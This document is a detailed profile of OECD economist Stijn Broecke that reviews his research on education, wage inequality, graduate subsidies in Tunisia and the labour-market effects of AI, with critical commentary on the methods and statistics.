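# Stijn Broecke: the career of the economist leading the OECD's work on the future of work

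## Education and analytical work in the UK government

Stijn Broecke is a Senior Economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 member countries that produces data and policy advice. He leads the OECD's work on the future of work in its Directorate for Employment, Labour and Social Affairs (ELS), which studies jobs, wages, skills and social policy. His early publications are about English schools and British universities.

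According to his profile on the website of IZA, a network of labour economists, Stijn Broecke has an MPhil in Development Studies from Cambridge and a PhD in Economics from Royal Holloway, University of London. The profile lists his employers as Mozambique's Ministry of Health, the UK Civil Service, the African Development Bank and the OECD. IZA World of Labour, the network's site for policy summaries, gives his job titles as Economic Adviser in the civil service and Economist at the African Development Bank.

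Published sources give few dates for Broecke's education and early career. They don't give the year of his Cambridge degree, or the year or job title for his work in Mozambique. His early posts are listed here in the order his profiles give them, which may not be chronological. According to an OECD speaker biography for a 2024 event, he had spent 20 years in government and international organisations, which would put his first job around 2004 if the figure is exact.

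His publications fix the later steps better. He wrote *Ethnicity and degree attainment* (2006) with Tom Nicholls at the Department for Education and Skills, and *Gender Gaps in Higher Education Participation* (2008) with Joseph Hamed at the Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills. On *Does Offering More Science at School Increase the Supply of Scientists?* (2010) his affiliation is Royal Holloway. RePEc's *Stijn Broecke*, his page in a database of economics papers, has a working paper for the African Development Bank in 2012 and an article in an OECD journal in 2015, so he probably moved to Paris somewhere in between. (RePEc also puts the ethnicity report in 2007.)

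IZA lists pensions and child poverty among the subjects he has worked on, but no profile gives a department or year for either. He may have worked on them in another civil service post, but this is a guess, because the list covers his work for all his employers.

The two government reports and the academic papers that followed share a problem that economists call selection. People who end up in different schools, universities or degree classes were different to begin with, so a raw gap between two groups reflects both the effect of the school or university and the differences between the people who went there. Economists usually start by controlling for a factor, which means comparing people who are alike on it, but they can do this only for factors that have been measured. The most important factor here is prior attainment, the grades a student has before entering university.

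### Ethnicity and degree class

Officials already knew that young people from ethnic minorities in England entered higher education at higher rates than White people but left with lower degree classes. It was less clear how much of the gap in degree classes was due to entry grades, subject and type of university. Broecke and Nicholls tried to find out by comparing students who were similar in these respects.

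They began with records of 341,412 people who had qualified in 2004/05 and cut them down to 66,649. Those who remained came from England, had entered in 2002/03 with A levels or an equivalent as their highest qualification, had complete records and had finished a classified degree in three years. The controls were:

- gender, age and disability
- entry grades, in points on the scale that the university admissions service UCAS uses, and whether they came from academic or vocational courses
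- subject of study
- deprivation in the home neighbourhood
- whether the university belonged to the Russell Group, an association of research universities
- whether the student lived at home

Broecke and Nicholls used an ordered regression to analyse degree class, which has four levels: third or pass, lower second, upper second and first. The regression estimates how much each characteristic multiplies the odds of getting above a third, above a lower second, and a first, where the odds are the chance of getting that result divided by the chance of not getting it. The standard version assumes that the multiplier is the same at all three thresholds. Broecke and Nicholls tested this assumption and dropped it for the characteristics where it failed, including gender. Women's odds of getting above a third were 1.84 times men's, and their odds of getting above a lower second were 1.46 times men's,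 but there was no significant difference for firsts. The assumption held for ethnicity, so each ethnic group has a single multiplier for all three thresholds. Relative to White UK and Irish graduates, it was 0.57 for Black African graduates, 0.56 for Chinese, 0.60 for Black Caribbean and 0.75 for Indian.

Before any controls, 66% of the White UK and Irish graduates in the sample had a first or upper second, against 43% of the Black African graduates, a gap of 23 points. With the controls, the figures were 68% and 54%, a gap of 14. (Among everyone who qualified that year the gap was 29 points, so narrowing the sample had already removed six.) The gap for Bangladeshi graduates fell from 13 points to 5, but the gap for Chinese graduates went from 13 to 14, so the factors Broecke and Nicholls had measured explained none of it.

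They did not take the remaining gap as proof of bias in universities. They had no data on paid work in term time, parents' income and education, the student's previous school or college, or whether English was an additional language. UCAS points are also a rough measure of attainment. Their data covered only students who finished, so part of the gap would come from dropout if the minority students who left were stronger than the White students who left. They thought better data would narrow the gap further, but declined to guess whether it would close it.

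The sample also leaves out most Black African graduates. Black African students were much more likely than White students to enter with other kinds of qualification. The final model includes only 815 of the 7,365 who graduated that year, so the 14-point gap applies to only about a ninth of them. These caveats mean that bias is unproven, but they are not evidence against it.

### Gender and entry to university

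Broecke and Hamed's 2008 report studied the gender gap in entry to higher education in England. On official figures for 2005/06, a 17-year-old girl had a 37.7% chance of entering higher education by the age of 20, and a boy 30.5%, a gap of 7.2 percentage points. The report examined whether the gap opened at entry or was already there in the results of GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16.

They used two sources. The Youth Cohort Study surveyed the same young people repeatedly from the age of 16. Of the 12,005 state-school pupils in England who answered its first round, 3,787 were left by the fourth, and boys and weaker pupils dropped out faster. Partly for that reason, it exaggerated the gap between women and men in higher education, putting it at 11 percentage points by age 19. The second source, which was new, linked school records for more than 550,000 state-school pupils to university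 records. In that data, 32% of women and 25% of men were in higher education by 19.

Broecke and Hamed sorted the pupils in the linked data into fifteen groups by GCSE score. Within the groups the gender gap nearly vanished, and the largest differences were 1.3 points in favour of men and 0.6 in favour of women. They then ran 18 regressions on the same data, counting GCSE results in different ways. In eight of them gender made no statistically significant difference, even with half a million cases. The others mostly favoured women at 18 and men at 19, but the differences were tiny. In one model, a man and a woman with average GCSEs differed by 0.4 points in their chance of being in higher education by 19, whereas one grade more in one GCSE was associated with a difference of 2.3 points. They therefore found no conclusive gender difference once they controlled for GCSE results.

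Broecke and Hamed used the same method to compare students by ethnicity and family income. At equal GCSE results, the chance of being in higher education by 19 was 18.0 percentage points higher for a Black student than for a White one, 22.7 points higher for a Chinese student and 25.4 points higher for an Asian student. For pupils on free school meals, the usual marker of low family income, it was 3.5 points lower. GCSE results explained most of the raw gap by income, and Broecke and Hamed calculated that closing the rest among high-scoring pupils would bring only about 700 more young people into higher education. They could not explain the ethnic difference, which contrasts with the earlier report's finding that, at equal grades, most minority groups were less likely to leave university with a good degree.

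Broecke and Hamed advised concentrating on raising boys' attainment before university. That advice follows only if weak GCSE results keep boys from going to university. They conceded that the causation could run the other way, since a boy who decides early to leave school at 16 has little reason to work for his exams. In that case, controlling for GCSE results would mask the effect of that decision.

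### The doctorate and triple science

Royal Holloway dates Broecke's thesis, *Empirical Essays in the Economics of Education*, to 2011 and the award of the degree to 1 February 2012. Its three chapters, on science teaching, university selectivity and league tables, became journal articles in 2013, 2012 and 2015 respectively. Arnaud Chevalier, whom Broecke and Hamed had thanked for comments on the gender report, supervised the thesis. Broecke drafted the first chapter during a fellowship from the Economic and Social Research Council.

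The reports had controlled for factors that were in the records. In his thesis, Broecke tried to account for factors the records left out, such as ambition or motivation, by looking for situations in which otherwise similar people had ended up in different places.

Pupils who take triple science study biology, chemistry and physics as three separate GCSEs. Most pupils in England took double science, a combined course worth two GCSEs. Business and scientific bodies pressed for more triple science, and in 2007 the government announced that every pupil who reached a set standard in science at 14 would be able to take it. Triple-science pupils go on to take science A levels, the exams at 18, far more often than others. FFT Education Datalab's *The long term outcomes associated with Key Stage 4 science options* (2023) estimates that, among pupils who finished their GCSEs in 2017, the odds of taking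 A-level chemistry were 4.4 times as high for triple-science pupils as for double-science pupils. But triple science attracts strong pupils who like science, and many of them would have taken chemistry anyway.

Broecke avoided this problem by studying schools that changed whether they offered triple science. Between the GCSE years of 2002 and 2003, 192 state schools began to offer it and 145 stopped. Successive year groups in the same school should be much alike, so he compared the change in outcomes at these schools with the change at schools that had not switched. He counted everyone in the year group, whether or not they took the course, because selection also affects which pupils take it.

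The figures for passing two A levels indicate how much selection there was. Pupils at schools that offered triple science were 40.5% more likely to pass two. Controls for their background and earlier test scores cut that to 7.9%, and controls for their year group and school resources cut it to 1.4%. No significant effect remained in the comparison within schools.

Some effects remained. Among A-level students, being offered triple science raised the chance of taking chemistry by 8.3%, and among those who took physics it raised the chance of an A grade by 15.0%. These are relative increases; for chemistry the rise was 0.8 percentage points on a base of about 10%. Broecke also reports a 13.4% increase for taking mathematics, which looks like a mistake. His tables show a rise of 1.0 percentage point on a base of 14.3%, or about 7%. Dividing by the base for physics instead gives roughly 13.4%.

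Of the seventeen outcomes Broecke tested, three were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance alone. He found no significant overall effect on what pupils went on to study at university, which was the policy's ultimate aim. His claim that the benefits went to boys has some support, at least in mathematics, where the estimated rise was 1.7 points for boys and 0.2 for girls. The claim that poorer pupils gained most has weaker support. For chemistry, the estimates were 1.3 points in the more deprived half and 0.6 in the less deprived half, but the margins of error were wide enough that the difference could be due to chance.

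Broecke's results could also reflect another change in the switching schools at the same time, such as a good physics teacher arriving or leaving. His data showed how many teachers a school had but not what they taught. He found no positive effect on A-level English, which argues against a general improvement in the school but does not rule out a change of physics teacher. Later work is more favourable to the policy than his results were. De Philippis (2016), in *Essays in economics of education*, used the staggered timing of a reform that led schools to offer more science to able 14-year-olds, and found that it raised both enrolment and graduation in science and technology degrees.

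### University selectivity and earnings

Graduates of more selective universities earn more, but they might have earned more wherever they studied. Broecke gives the example of a student whose charisma impresses an admissions interviewer and, later, an employer. A researcher who cannot observe charisma will attribute the higher salary to the university.

Dale and Krueger had tackled this problem in the United States in 2002 by comparing students accepted by similar colleges. They found that those who went to more selective colleges earned about the same as the rest. But the students had still chosen among their offers, and the brightest tended to choose the most selective college.

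British admissions rules largely remove that last choice. Applicants hold at most two offers, a firm choice and an insurance choice, usually on condition of certain exam grades. Anyone who meets the firm university's conditions has to go there. Anyone who misses them goes to the insurance university, provided its own conditions are met. Broecke grouped graduates who had named the same two universities. The same institutions had thought them worth an offer, they had expressed the same preferences, and what separated them was whether they made the grades. Since those who did also had better grades on average, he controlled for grades too:

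ln W = β₀ + β₁ SELECT + β₂ f(TARIFF) + β₃ x + δ + ε

W is earnings, SELECT is the average entry points of students at the university attended, TARIFF is the graduate's own points, x is a set of personal characteristics, δ is a constant for each group with the same two choices, and ε is the residual. β₁ is the return to selectivity.

The data covered 3,537 people who left university in 2004/05, with their earnings about three and a half years later. Without controls, attending a university one standard deviation more selective was associated with 9.7% higher earnings. This premium fell to 8.3% when he compared people within the same group, and to about 7% when he also controlled for their own grades. It stayed at about 7% when he added his remaining controls. On these numbers, selection accounts for a little over a quarter of the raw premium.

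The estimate rests on fewer people than the sample suggests. Graduates had gone to universities of different selectivity in only 230 of the 837 groups, which leaves 1,393 people to identify the effect, and the survey behind the earnings data had a response rate of 26%. Broecke also could not see the offers. If tutors asked for lower grades from candidates who impressed them, the result still partly reflects merit that the data do not record. People who make their grades may also perform better under pressure, and employers may pay for that. He tested whether anything besides grades predicted who reached their first choice, and only two of some fifty characteristics did, both weakly. This is reassuring, although the test covers only traits that were in the data.

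He thought the most likely explanation for the American result was that nearly all of Dale and Krueger's colleges were highly selective, which left little variation for detecting an effect. He left open whether selective universities make people more productive or whether employers simply judge graduates by their university's name.

### League tables

The last chapter is about newspaper rankings of universities, where selection takes a slightly different form. Highly ranked universities attract many strong applicants, but they would do so even if nobody published a ranking. Broecke therefore compared each university with itself over time, using applications from 2002 to 2009 and controlling for its previous rank and for national trends. The erratic rankings helped. The average university moved 12 places a year in the *Guardian* table, partly because the compilers kept changing the formula,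 and a fall caused by a new formula has little to do with the university's quality.

A university that fell ten places in the *Guardian* ranking lost about 100 applications from UK students, or 0.66% of the average. The estimate for the *Times* ranking was similar in size but not statistically significant. Applicants' average entry points also fell, by between 0.5% and 0.9% depending on the ranking. Russell Group universities lost a larger share of applications after a ten-place fall, 2.7% for the *Guardian* ranking and 6.2% for the *Times*. But they moved by an average of only 2.7 places a year in the *Times*, so falls of ten places were rare.

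Some universities may have lost both rank and applicants because they were in real decline. Broecke tested for this by allowing each university its own trend, and the findings for UK applicants held. Soo had earlier found that the *Sunday Times* ranking made no difference to applications from UK students, but Broecke's effects are small enough that the two results hardly conflict.

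## Research on skills, wages and employment in Africa and at the OECD

At the African Development Bank, Broecke moved from studying British students to studying African graduates. In 2009/10, a year before Tunisia's revolution, nearly one in four Tunisian graduates were unemployed. The government's largest employment programme was the SIVP (*Stage d'Initiation à la Vie Professionnelle*), a wage subsidy for graduates looking for their first job. The state paid them 100 to 250 dinars a month, about €50 to €125, for a year. Employers could top this up tax-free and paid no social security contributions. *Tackling Graduate Unemployment through Employment Subsidies* (Broecke, 2012) compared graduates who had taken the subsidy with those who had not.

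He used a survey of 2004 graduates, interviewed in 2005 and 2007. His final analysis covers 3,511 of them, including 834 who had held a subsidised post. In his British work he had found rules or accidents that separated similar people, but he found none in Tunisia. He therefore used matching, which means estimating each graduate's probability of joining the programme from measured characteristics such as degree and region, then comparing participants with non-participants who had a similar probability. In late 2007 participants were 8.0 percentage points less likely to be out of work and 21.5 points more likely to have a private-sector job. They were also 15.6 points less likely to have an open-ended contract, partly because many non-participants had become public-sector teachers.

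Broecke did not claim that the subsidy caused these differences, because matching cannot account for unmeasured traits. He suspected that connections or personality helped people get a subsidised post. In the workshop version of the paper, he reported that 76% of participants had done an internship during their studies, compared with 61.5% of the rest.

He was more certain about who received the subsidies. The programme worked on a first-come, first-served basis. Graduates from the poor South East were 10 percentage points more likely than those from Greater Tunis to spend their first three months unemployed, but 14 points less likely to get a subsidy. In 2012 he called the programme not very cost-effective, but his later estimate was more favourable. If the 8-point effect was real, subsidies for about 9,500 graduates put 760 more people in work at a cost of roughly 18,000 dinars (€9,000)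 each, towards the low end of estimates for American hiring subsidies. But that effect would also mean that the subsidy made no difference to whether about 92 in every 100 participants had a job. He recommended aiming the programme at graduates with the highest risk of unemployment and combining it with training or help with job search. It has since grown from about 45,000 graduates in 2011 to over 98,000 in 2020.

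In *The Returns to Education in Africa*, Barouni and Broecke (2014) estimated the returns to education in 12 African countries, using the same methods for each. Returns were lowest for basic education, at 7–10%, and were 25–30% for both upper secondary and tertiary education. For comparison, Psacharopoulos and Patrinos, in *Returns to investment in education*, put the worldwide average at 9% for each year of schooling.

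Schooling can also affect whether a person has a job, which a comparison of wages alone would miss. When Barouni and Broecke allowed for the risk of joblessness, the returns rose, especially for basic education and for women with tertiary education. They warned that estimates for individual countries depend heavily on the method used. Their results also do not show whether governments should put secondary schools and universities first, because advocates of primary schooling in Africa had relied on its high *social* returns, which count the public cost of education as well as the pupil's.

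Broecke had moved to the OECD by 2013, though no published source gives the exact date. He listed the OECD as his affiliation on that year's workshop version of the Tunisia paper and thanked the African Development Bank's research department, where he had drafted much of it. The earliest OECD post in his profiles is Labour Market Economist in the Employment Analysis and Policy division of ELS, which appears in his profile on the Competition Policy International website. According to the same profile, he became an IZA research fellow in July 2016.

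### Why pay is more unequal in some countries

His main research project in these years was about wage inequality. A common measure of it, the P90/P10 ratio, divides the wage of someone who earns more than 90% of workers by the wage of someone who earns more than 10%. In *Wage Inequality and Cognitive Skills*, Broecke, Quintini and Vandeweyer (2018) put the ratio for hourly pay at 4.81 in the United States and 2.18 in Sweden. Economists disagree about how much of such gaps comes from differences in cognitive skills and how much from labour-market institutions.

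Glenda Quintini was Broecke's colleague at the OECD, and Marieke Vandeweyer was a researcher at the University of Leuven who later worked there too. The three published several versions of their argument between 2015 and 2018, stating that the views were their own, not the OECD's.

Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn had made the case for institutions. They divided the difference in wage inequality between the United States and other countries into a part due to workers' skills, a part due to the price of skills (how much more employers pay for them), and an unexplained remainder. In *Do Cognitive Test Scores Explain Higher US Wage Inequality?* (2001), they found that prices mattered considerably more than the distribution of test scores. In a 2016 summary of the debate for IZA World of Labor, Broecke gives their estimate for test scores as 3–13% of the gap. He gives their estimate for prices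 as 18–55% in one place and 28–55% in another. Devroye and Freeman had put the share due to skills inequality at about 7%. They also found that most of the difference between countries lay among workers with the same skills and other measured characteristics, which is hard to explain by differences in skills.

Four countries in the 2018 chapter show how strong this case is. The skill figures are for numeracy, and workers count as "highly skilled" if they score above a cut-off that a third of workers in the average country pass.

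| Country | Average score | P90/P10 of scores | Highly skilled | P90/P10 of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261 | 1.75 | 24.6% | 4.81 |
| France | 261 | 1.73 | 25.2% | 2.56 |
| Sweden | 287 | 1.55 | 42.1% | 2.18 |
| Japan | 292 | 1.46 | 47.4% | 4.08 |

French and American workers have almost identical skills, but the American wage ratio is nearly twice the French one. Japanese workers have high, evenly spread skills but very unequal pay. Unions are an obvious possible explanation for the French case. A chart in *Why Is Wage Inequality so High in the US?* (Quintini, Broecke and Vandeweyer, 2015) shows that France has one of the three highest rates of union coverage among 22 countries and the United States has the second lowest.

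Jovicic, Paccagnella and Pena repeated the exercise in 2014 and 2015 with newer data and again found that skills explained little. They concluded that institutions must be the main cause. Broecke, Quintini and Vandeweyer accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion, because the price of a skill also depends on how many people have it and how many employers want it. Leuven, Oosterbeek and van Ophem had made the same objection to Blau and Kahn in 2004.

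In a hypothetical example, two countries each have 100 workers, with the same minimum wage and the same unions, and employers in both want 40 skilled workers. Country A has 40, who earn €30 an hour while everyone else earns €20. Country B has only 25, so employers bid their pay up to €40, while everyone else earns €20. The P90/P10 ratio is 1.5 in A and 2 in B.

A shortage of skilled workers caused the whole gap, and institutions played no part. The standard calculation still attributes all of the gap to prices and none to skills. It applies A's skill mix to B but keeps B's pay rates, so B has 40 workers on €40 and 60 on €20, and its ratio remains 2.

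### Measuring supply and demand

Broecke and his co-authors used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tested about 166,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 24 countries. They took numeracy scores and hourly wages from the 22 OECD countries in the survey, including those of 2,793 workers in the United States.

They began with their own version of the standard calculation. They sorted workers into bands of five numeracy points and then gave the United States the skills of another country, x, by multiplying the weight of each American in band s by

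Ψₛ = θₛ,ₓ / θₛ,ᵤₛ

where θ is the share of a country's workers in that band. If a band held 6% of workers in country x and 3% in the United States, each American in it would count twice. To apply the other country's prices, they left the weights alone and changed each American's log wage, y, by the difference between the two countries' average log wages in the same band:

y′ = y + (ȳₛ,ₓ − ȳₛ,ᵤₛ)

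Skill prices explained nearly a third of the P90/P10 gap on average, excluding the outliers Estonia and Korea. Skill levels explained none of it, since with other countries' skills the American gap would on average have been about a tenth wider. The reason is that American pay rises most steeply in the upper half of the skill range, so if pay rates stay fixed, better skills raise wages in the middle by more than wages at the bottom. In reality, a larger supply of skilled workers should bring their pay down.

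The next step was to measure supply and demand. Broecke and colleagues divided the workforce of the average country into three equal groups (low, medium and high skill) and applied the same cut-offs everywhere. For each group they calculated

net supply = ln(American share / other country's share) − demand index

The demand index is higher when the mix of industries and occupations favours a skill group more in the United States than in the other country. In the comparison with Sweden, the supply term for highly skilled workers is ln(24.6/42.1), or −0.54. Subtracting the demand index of 0.01 gives a net supply of −0.55. Demand for highly skilled workers is therefore about the same in the two countries, but supply is much lower in the United States.

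They then tested whether larger differences in net supply went with larger differences in inequality across the 21 comparisons with the United States. In the top half of the wage distribution, measured by P90/P50, the net supply of high- relative to medium-skilled workers accounted for 29% of the difference. For P90/P10 the figure was 5%, and in the bottom half it was practically zero.

The 29% is the regression's R², the share of the variation among the 21 comparisons that net supply accounts for, though they describe it as a share of the higher American ratio. Net supply accounts for a similar share, about a quarter, of the average American gap. That gap is about 0.225 in logs, and in the regression it falls to 0.170 when net supply is equal.

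Institutions might still explain the pattern if countries with many skilled workers also have strong unions. Broecke and his co-authors therefore controlled for minimum wages, employment protection, collective bargaining coverage, the size of the public sector and unemployment benefits. Net supply remained statistically significant in the top half, but its estimated effect fell from −0.27 to −0.16 with all the controls included.

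The same regressions also contain strong evidence for the other side. Adding bargaining coverage alone raised the share of variation explained from 29% to 81% in the top half, and from 5% to 71% for P90/P10. A country's bargaining coverage is therefore a much better guide to its wage inequality than its supply of skills. The three authors warned against reading any of these relationships as causal, because they had data for only one point in time, institutions tend to occur together, and governments may change them in response to inequality.

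Broecke and his co-authors also tried to reproduce results that Leuven, Oosterbeek and van Ophem had obtained from older data. Leuven's team had found that net supply explained 44% of the variation between countries in the pay gap between high- and low-skilled workers, and 58% of the variation in the gap between medium- and low-skilled workers. With the newer data, the same method gave 22% and 19% respectively. Broecke and his co-authors could not tell whether the relationship had weakened or whether the different set of countries explained the change.

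### Skills against institutions

These regressions do not compare skills and institutions on equal terms. In *Why is wage inequality so high in the United States?*, Broecke, Quintini and Vandeweyer (2015) tried to make an equal comparison by simulating American wages with one feature at a time taken from another country. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. To simulate supply and demand, they estimated how both affect pay across 25 skill groups in each of the 21 comparisons, then adjusted American wages accordingly.

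On average, differences in the spread of skills accounted for 15% of the gap with other countries, and supply and demand for 28%. Minimum wages accounted for 7% and union coverage for about 40%. Broecke and his co-authors concluded that skills were at least as important as institutions.

Their averages do not support such a strong claim. The two skill figures add up to 43%, compared with 47% for the two institutions, and the 43% may count some of the same differences twice. The figure for supply and demand also depends heavily on countries that are nearly as unequal as the United States. Japan's Gini is 0.33 and the American one is 0.34, a gap so small that even a modest effect makes up a very large share of it, and supply and demand "explain" 173%. Without Japan the average falls to 21%, and the median of all 21 comparisons is 15%. For France, the hardest case for the skills explanation,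 the figure is under 5%.

Broecke, Quintini and Vandeweyer stated the conclusion a little more cautiously in *Explaining international differences in wage inequality* (2017), writing that skills were "likely to be" at least as important as institutions. In the 2018 chapter, which they seem to have drafted before the 2015 paper, they claimed only that skills play some role.

Broecke and his co-authors accepted throughout that institutions mattered a good deal. In the 2015 simulations, supply and demand explained 38% of the gap in the top half of the wage distribution but only 0.4% in the bottom half, where they thought minimum wages and other wage-setting rules probably mattered more. In his IZA World of Labor article, Broecke recommended both skills policies and reform of labour-market institutions. He also acknowledged that a large part of the differences between countries remained unexplained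 (26–64% in Blau and Kahn's estimates). Part of it might reflect skills that the tests do not measure, such as perseverance and teamwork, or differences in pay between firms.

Broecke bases some of his case for skills policy on evidence from within countries. Workers in the top numeracy levels earn on average 60% more than those at the bottom, and differences in skills account for 72% of the wage gap between native- and foreign-born workers. These figures are a good reason to expect skills to affect who earns more in a given country, but they are weaker evidence about why one country is more unequal than another.

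Blau and Kahn responded to the supply-and-demand objection in 2005 by applying their decomposition to the literacy survey that Leuven's team had used. They still found that prices mattered more than the distribution of skills. This did not explain what sets the prices, which was the point of the objection, and they acknowledged that market forces could play a part. Neither they nor the researchers who used the newer data appear to have published a reply to Broecke, Quintini and Vandeweyer.

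### Employer learning and minimum wages

Broecke's work on university selectivity left open whether employers pay for what graduates can do or for the name of their university. His article *Experience and the returns to education and skill in OECD countries* (2015) examines the broader question of whether employers learn workers' real skills over time. An employer who cannot observe a new recruit's skills may set pay by qualifications. If employers learn, pay should depend less on qualifications and more on skills as workers gain experience. Testing this requires data on both skills and qualifications, because people with the same qualification can differ widely in skill.

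The minimum-wage research examines whether institutions that narrow pay gaps also price low-skilled workers out of jobs, in which case lower wage inequality could come with higher unemployment. Broecke and colleagues looked for this trade-off in the 2018 chapter and found little sign of it. Low-skilled Americans were 26% less likely to be employed than highly skilled ones, the same as the average across the 22 countries. They were also 3.6 times as likely to be unemployed, against an average of 2.5. The high inequality of American pay therefore did not come with better job prospects for low-skilled workers relative to everyone else. This comparison of countries does not isolate the effect of any one policy, though.

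In 2017 Broecke, Alessia Forti and Vandeweyer published a review of research on how minimum wages affect employment in emerging economies. It includes a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the estimates from many studies. EconPapers' *Details about Stijn Broecke* (2023) lists 37 citations of the review, the most for any of his papers there. The article on returns to education in Africa is second, with 21.

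## Leading the OECD's work on AI and jobs

In 2019 Broecke co-edited the *Employment Outlook*, the OECD's annual report on labour markets, which that year focused on the future of work. In his later summary, the volume took the cautiously optimistic view that digital technology, globalisation and ageing would bring opportunities as well as risks, and that mass technological unemployment was unlikely. At the end of 2019 employment rates in most OECD countries were at record highs, although firms had been automating for years.

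His work on AI followed soon afterwards. According to an OECD speaker biography from 2021, he led the Future of Work Initiative, the OECD's programme on how technology and other changes affect jobs and labour policy, and was in charge of several research projects on AI and the labour market. In the OECD biography for 2022 these had become "a large research programme". The OECD biography for 2026 goes back to "several research projects" and still has him as a Senior Economist in ELS. (A law firm's page from June 2026 places him at the OECD's "AI Observatory", but the OECD is the better authority on its own staff.)

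The OECD's main programme on AI and jobs is AI-WIPS (Artificial Intelligence in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills), funded by Germany's Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs. Broecke is probably one of its leaders. According to his profile on the AI Summit London website, he was co-leading a new OECD programme on the impact of AI on work and society, which sounds like AI-WIPS. The organisers used the profile for a June 2024 event, but the text is probably a few years older, because it mentions the 2019 *Outlook* and not its successor.

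That successor, the *Employment Outlook 2023*, focused on AI. Andrea Bassanini and Broecke edited it (OECD, 2023). Broecke was also lead author of the chapter introducing the subject, while colleagues led the chapters on job numbers, job quality, skills, ethics and collective bargaining. The introduction is therefore the volume's best guide to his own views.

### Broecke's position in 2023

In *Artificial intelligence and the labour market*, Broecke (2023) explained why the OECD was returning to the topic of the future of work after only four years. He printed two paragraphs about AI's effect on workers, then told readers that ChatGPT had written the second. He also reported that AI could already answer 80% of the literacy questions and two-thirds of the numeracy questions in the Survey of Adult Skills, the test he had used in his research on wage inequality.

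Earlier technologies had mostly automated routine tasks. AI could also do non-routine cognitive work, so the most exposed occupations included managers, scientists, engineers and lawyers. Broecke nevertheless found little evidence that AI had reduced employment so far. One possible reason he gave was that few firms had adopted it (fewer than 10% overall, but about one in three large firms). Another was that firms using AI might be waiting for people to resign or retire instead of dismissing them. In both cases, job losses could still come later.

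He wanted governments to act without waiting. He recommended training, collective bargaining and enforceable laws, and he rejected the idea that technology alone would decide the outcome. He also wrote that policy should rest on evidence and that little was known about AI's effects on workers. These positions are hard to reconcile if the aim is to prevent job losses that nobody has yet measured. They are easier to reconcile for the other risks he described, such as biased decisions, intrusive monitoring and unclear responsibility when something goes wrong, because examples of these already existed.

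In *Artificial intelligence and labour market matching* (2023), Broecke reviewed research on using AI to match people to jobs and interviewed people who work in the field. Recruiters, employment services and job sites were using AI to write job descriptions, find candidates, analyse CVs, draw up shortlists and schedule interviews, and in some cases to analyse candidates' faces and voices. These tools could save time and money, and might also produce better matches, make applying less frustrating and help to detect human bias. But they could themselves be unreliable or biased, invade applicants' privacy, or produce decisions that nobody could explain.

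Bias is on both lists because AI could make hiring either more or less fair. Human recruiters are biased too, and a firm can test a program for bias more systematically than it can test a manager. But in his *Outlook* chapter Broecke pointed out that an AI system makes far more decisions than a person, and faster, so a biased one could do much more harm. Whether AI makes hiring fairer therefore depends on whether anyone carries out the tests and acts on the results.

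### The 2022 surveys

The OECD surveyed employers and workers to find out what was happening inside firms. *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Lane, Williams and Broecke, 2023) reported the results. Marguerita Lane, the first author, is a labour market economist at the OECD. Her summary for a Korean journal, *AI 관련 사용자 및 노동자 대상 OECD 조사의 주요 결과* (Lane, 2023), gives the fullest account of who answered which question.

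The fieldwork took place in January and February 2022 and covered 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The best-known results come only from workers who used AI themselves, who numbered 2,143 according to Capgemini's *AI and Work*. About 80% of them said AI had improved their performance, and 8% said it had made it worse. For enjoyment of work, 63% reported an improvement and 14% a decline. Three-quarters said AI had increased the pace of their work, but they were not asked whether they minded.

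Other results cover different groups:

| Answer | Who answered | Finance | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely worried about losing their job to AI within ten years | Workers, whether or not they used AI | 19% | 14% |
| Not worried at all about this | Workers, whether or not they used AI | 46% | 50% |
| Knew of someone at their workplace who had lost a job because of AI | Workers at firms using AI | 20% | 15% |
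| Had consulted workers or their representatives about new technology | Employers using AI | 43% | 45% |
| Had retrained existing staff | Employers whose skill needs AI had changed | 64% | 71% |
| Had dismissed staff or waited for them to leave | Employers whose skill needs AI had changed | 17% | 14% |

The OECD has not always distinguished carefully between these groups. *Using AI in the Workplace* (2024) says that three in five workers are worried about losing their job to AI in the next ten years. That cannot be true of all the workers in the survey, since about half were not worried at all. AI users worried more than other workers, so the three-in-five figure may come from them or from workers at firms that used AI. In his *Outlook* chapter, Broecke put the share who were very or extremely worried at about 20%, which fits finance but is too high for manufacturing.

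AI users also tended to be younger than other workers and were more likely to be men and graduates. Among them, educated men were the most positive about AI's effects. The 80% figure therefore describes a fairly advantaged group. It also leaves out anyone who had lost their job to AI, because only people still in work could say whether AI had improved their performance.

Employers gave a more mixed account. More than half of those using AI said it had not changed how many people they employed, while about 25% said it had reduced the number and about 20% said it had increased it. These are shares of firms, so they don't show how many jobs were lost or gained.

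More than half of the AI users said that their employer had provided or paid for training to work with AI. Those who had received it were much more likely to report better working conditions, as were people whose employers had consulted staff about new technology. Lane describes an Austrian car manufacturer that consulted its works council, the body that represents employees, early on. The council commented on the training programme, encouraged staff to take part and gave guidance on who needed which course. Its involvement also reassured employees that the firm cared about job security while automating some of their tasks.

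This makes it plausible that consultation helps, but a single survey cannot prove it. Firms that train and consult their staff may be better employers in other ways, and their staff might have been happier with AI anyway. The same selection problem arose in Broecke's British studies.

### Jobs changed or jobs lost

The more reassuring reading of this evidence is that AI changes jobs more than it removes them. Apart from the surveys, the main support for this reading comes from nearly 100 case studies of firms in the same two sectors. Milanez (2023), in a companion paper also called *The impact of AI on the workplace*, found that firms reorganised jobs more often than they eliminated them, and moved people to tasks that humans still did better. When AI made someone's role unnecessary, the employer often found them other work or waited until they left. The OECD (2023) similarly concluded in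 its summary of the *Outlook* that AI had so far affected the quality of jobs more than their number.

But a firm that doesn't replace people who leave still ends up with fewer jobs. The people who lose out are those it would otherwise have hired, and the firm's employees or a visiting interviewer might not notice them because they don't work there. Fewer dismissals are good for existing staff, but they are little evidence of the prospects of someone looking for a first job.

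On a critical reading, such surveys come too late and too seldom to warn of displacement. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, nine months after the fieldwork ended. The OECD published the results in 2023 and did not repeat the surveys until 2026. Pearson (2025), the deputy director of ELS, was still presenting the 2022 figures on performance and enjoyment to officials in September 2025, on a slide headed "No sign of net job losses due to AI (yet)". By then the data were more than three and a half years old and described a workplace without generative AI.

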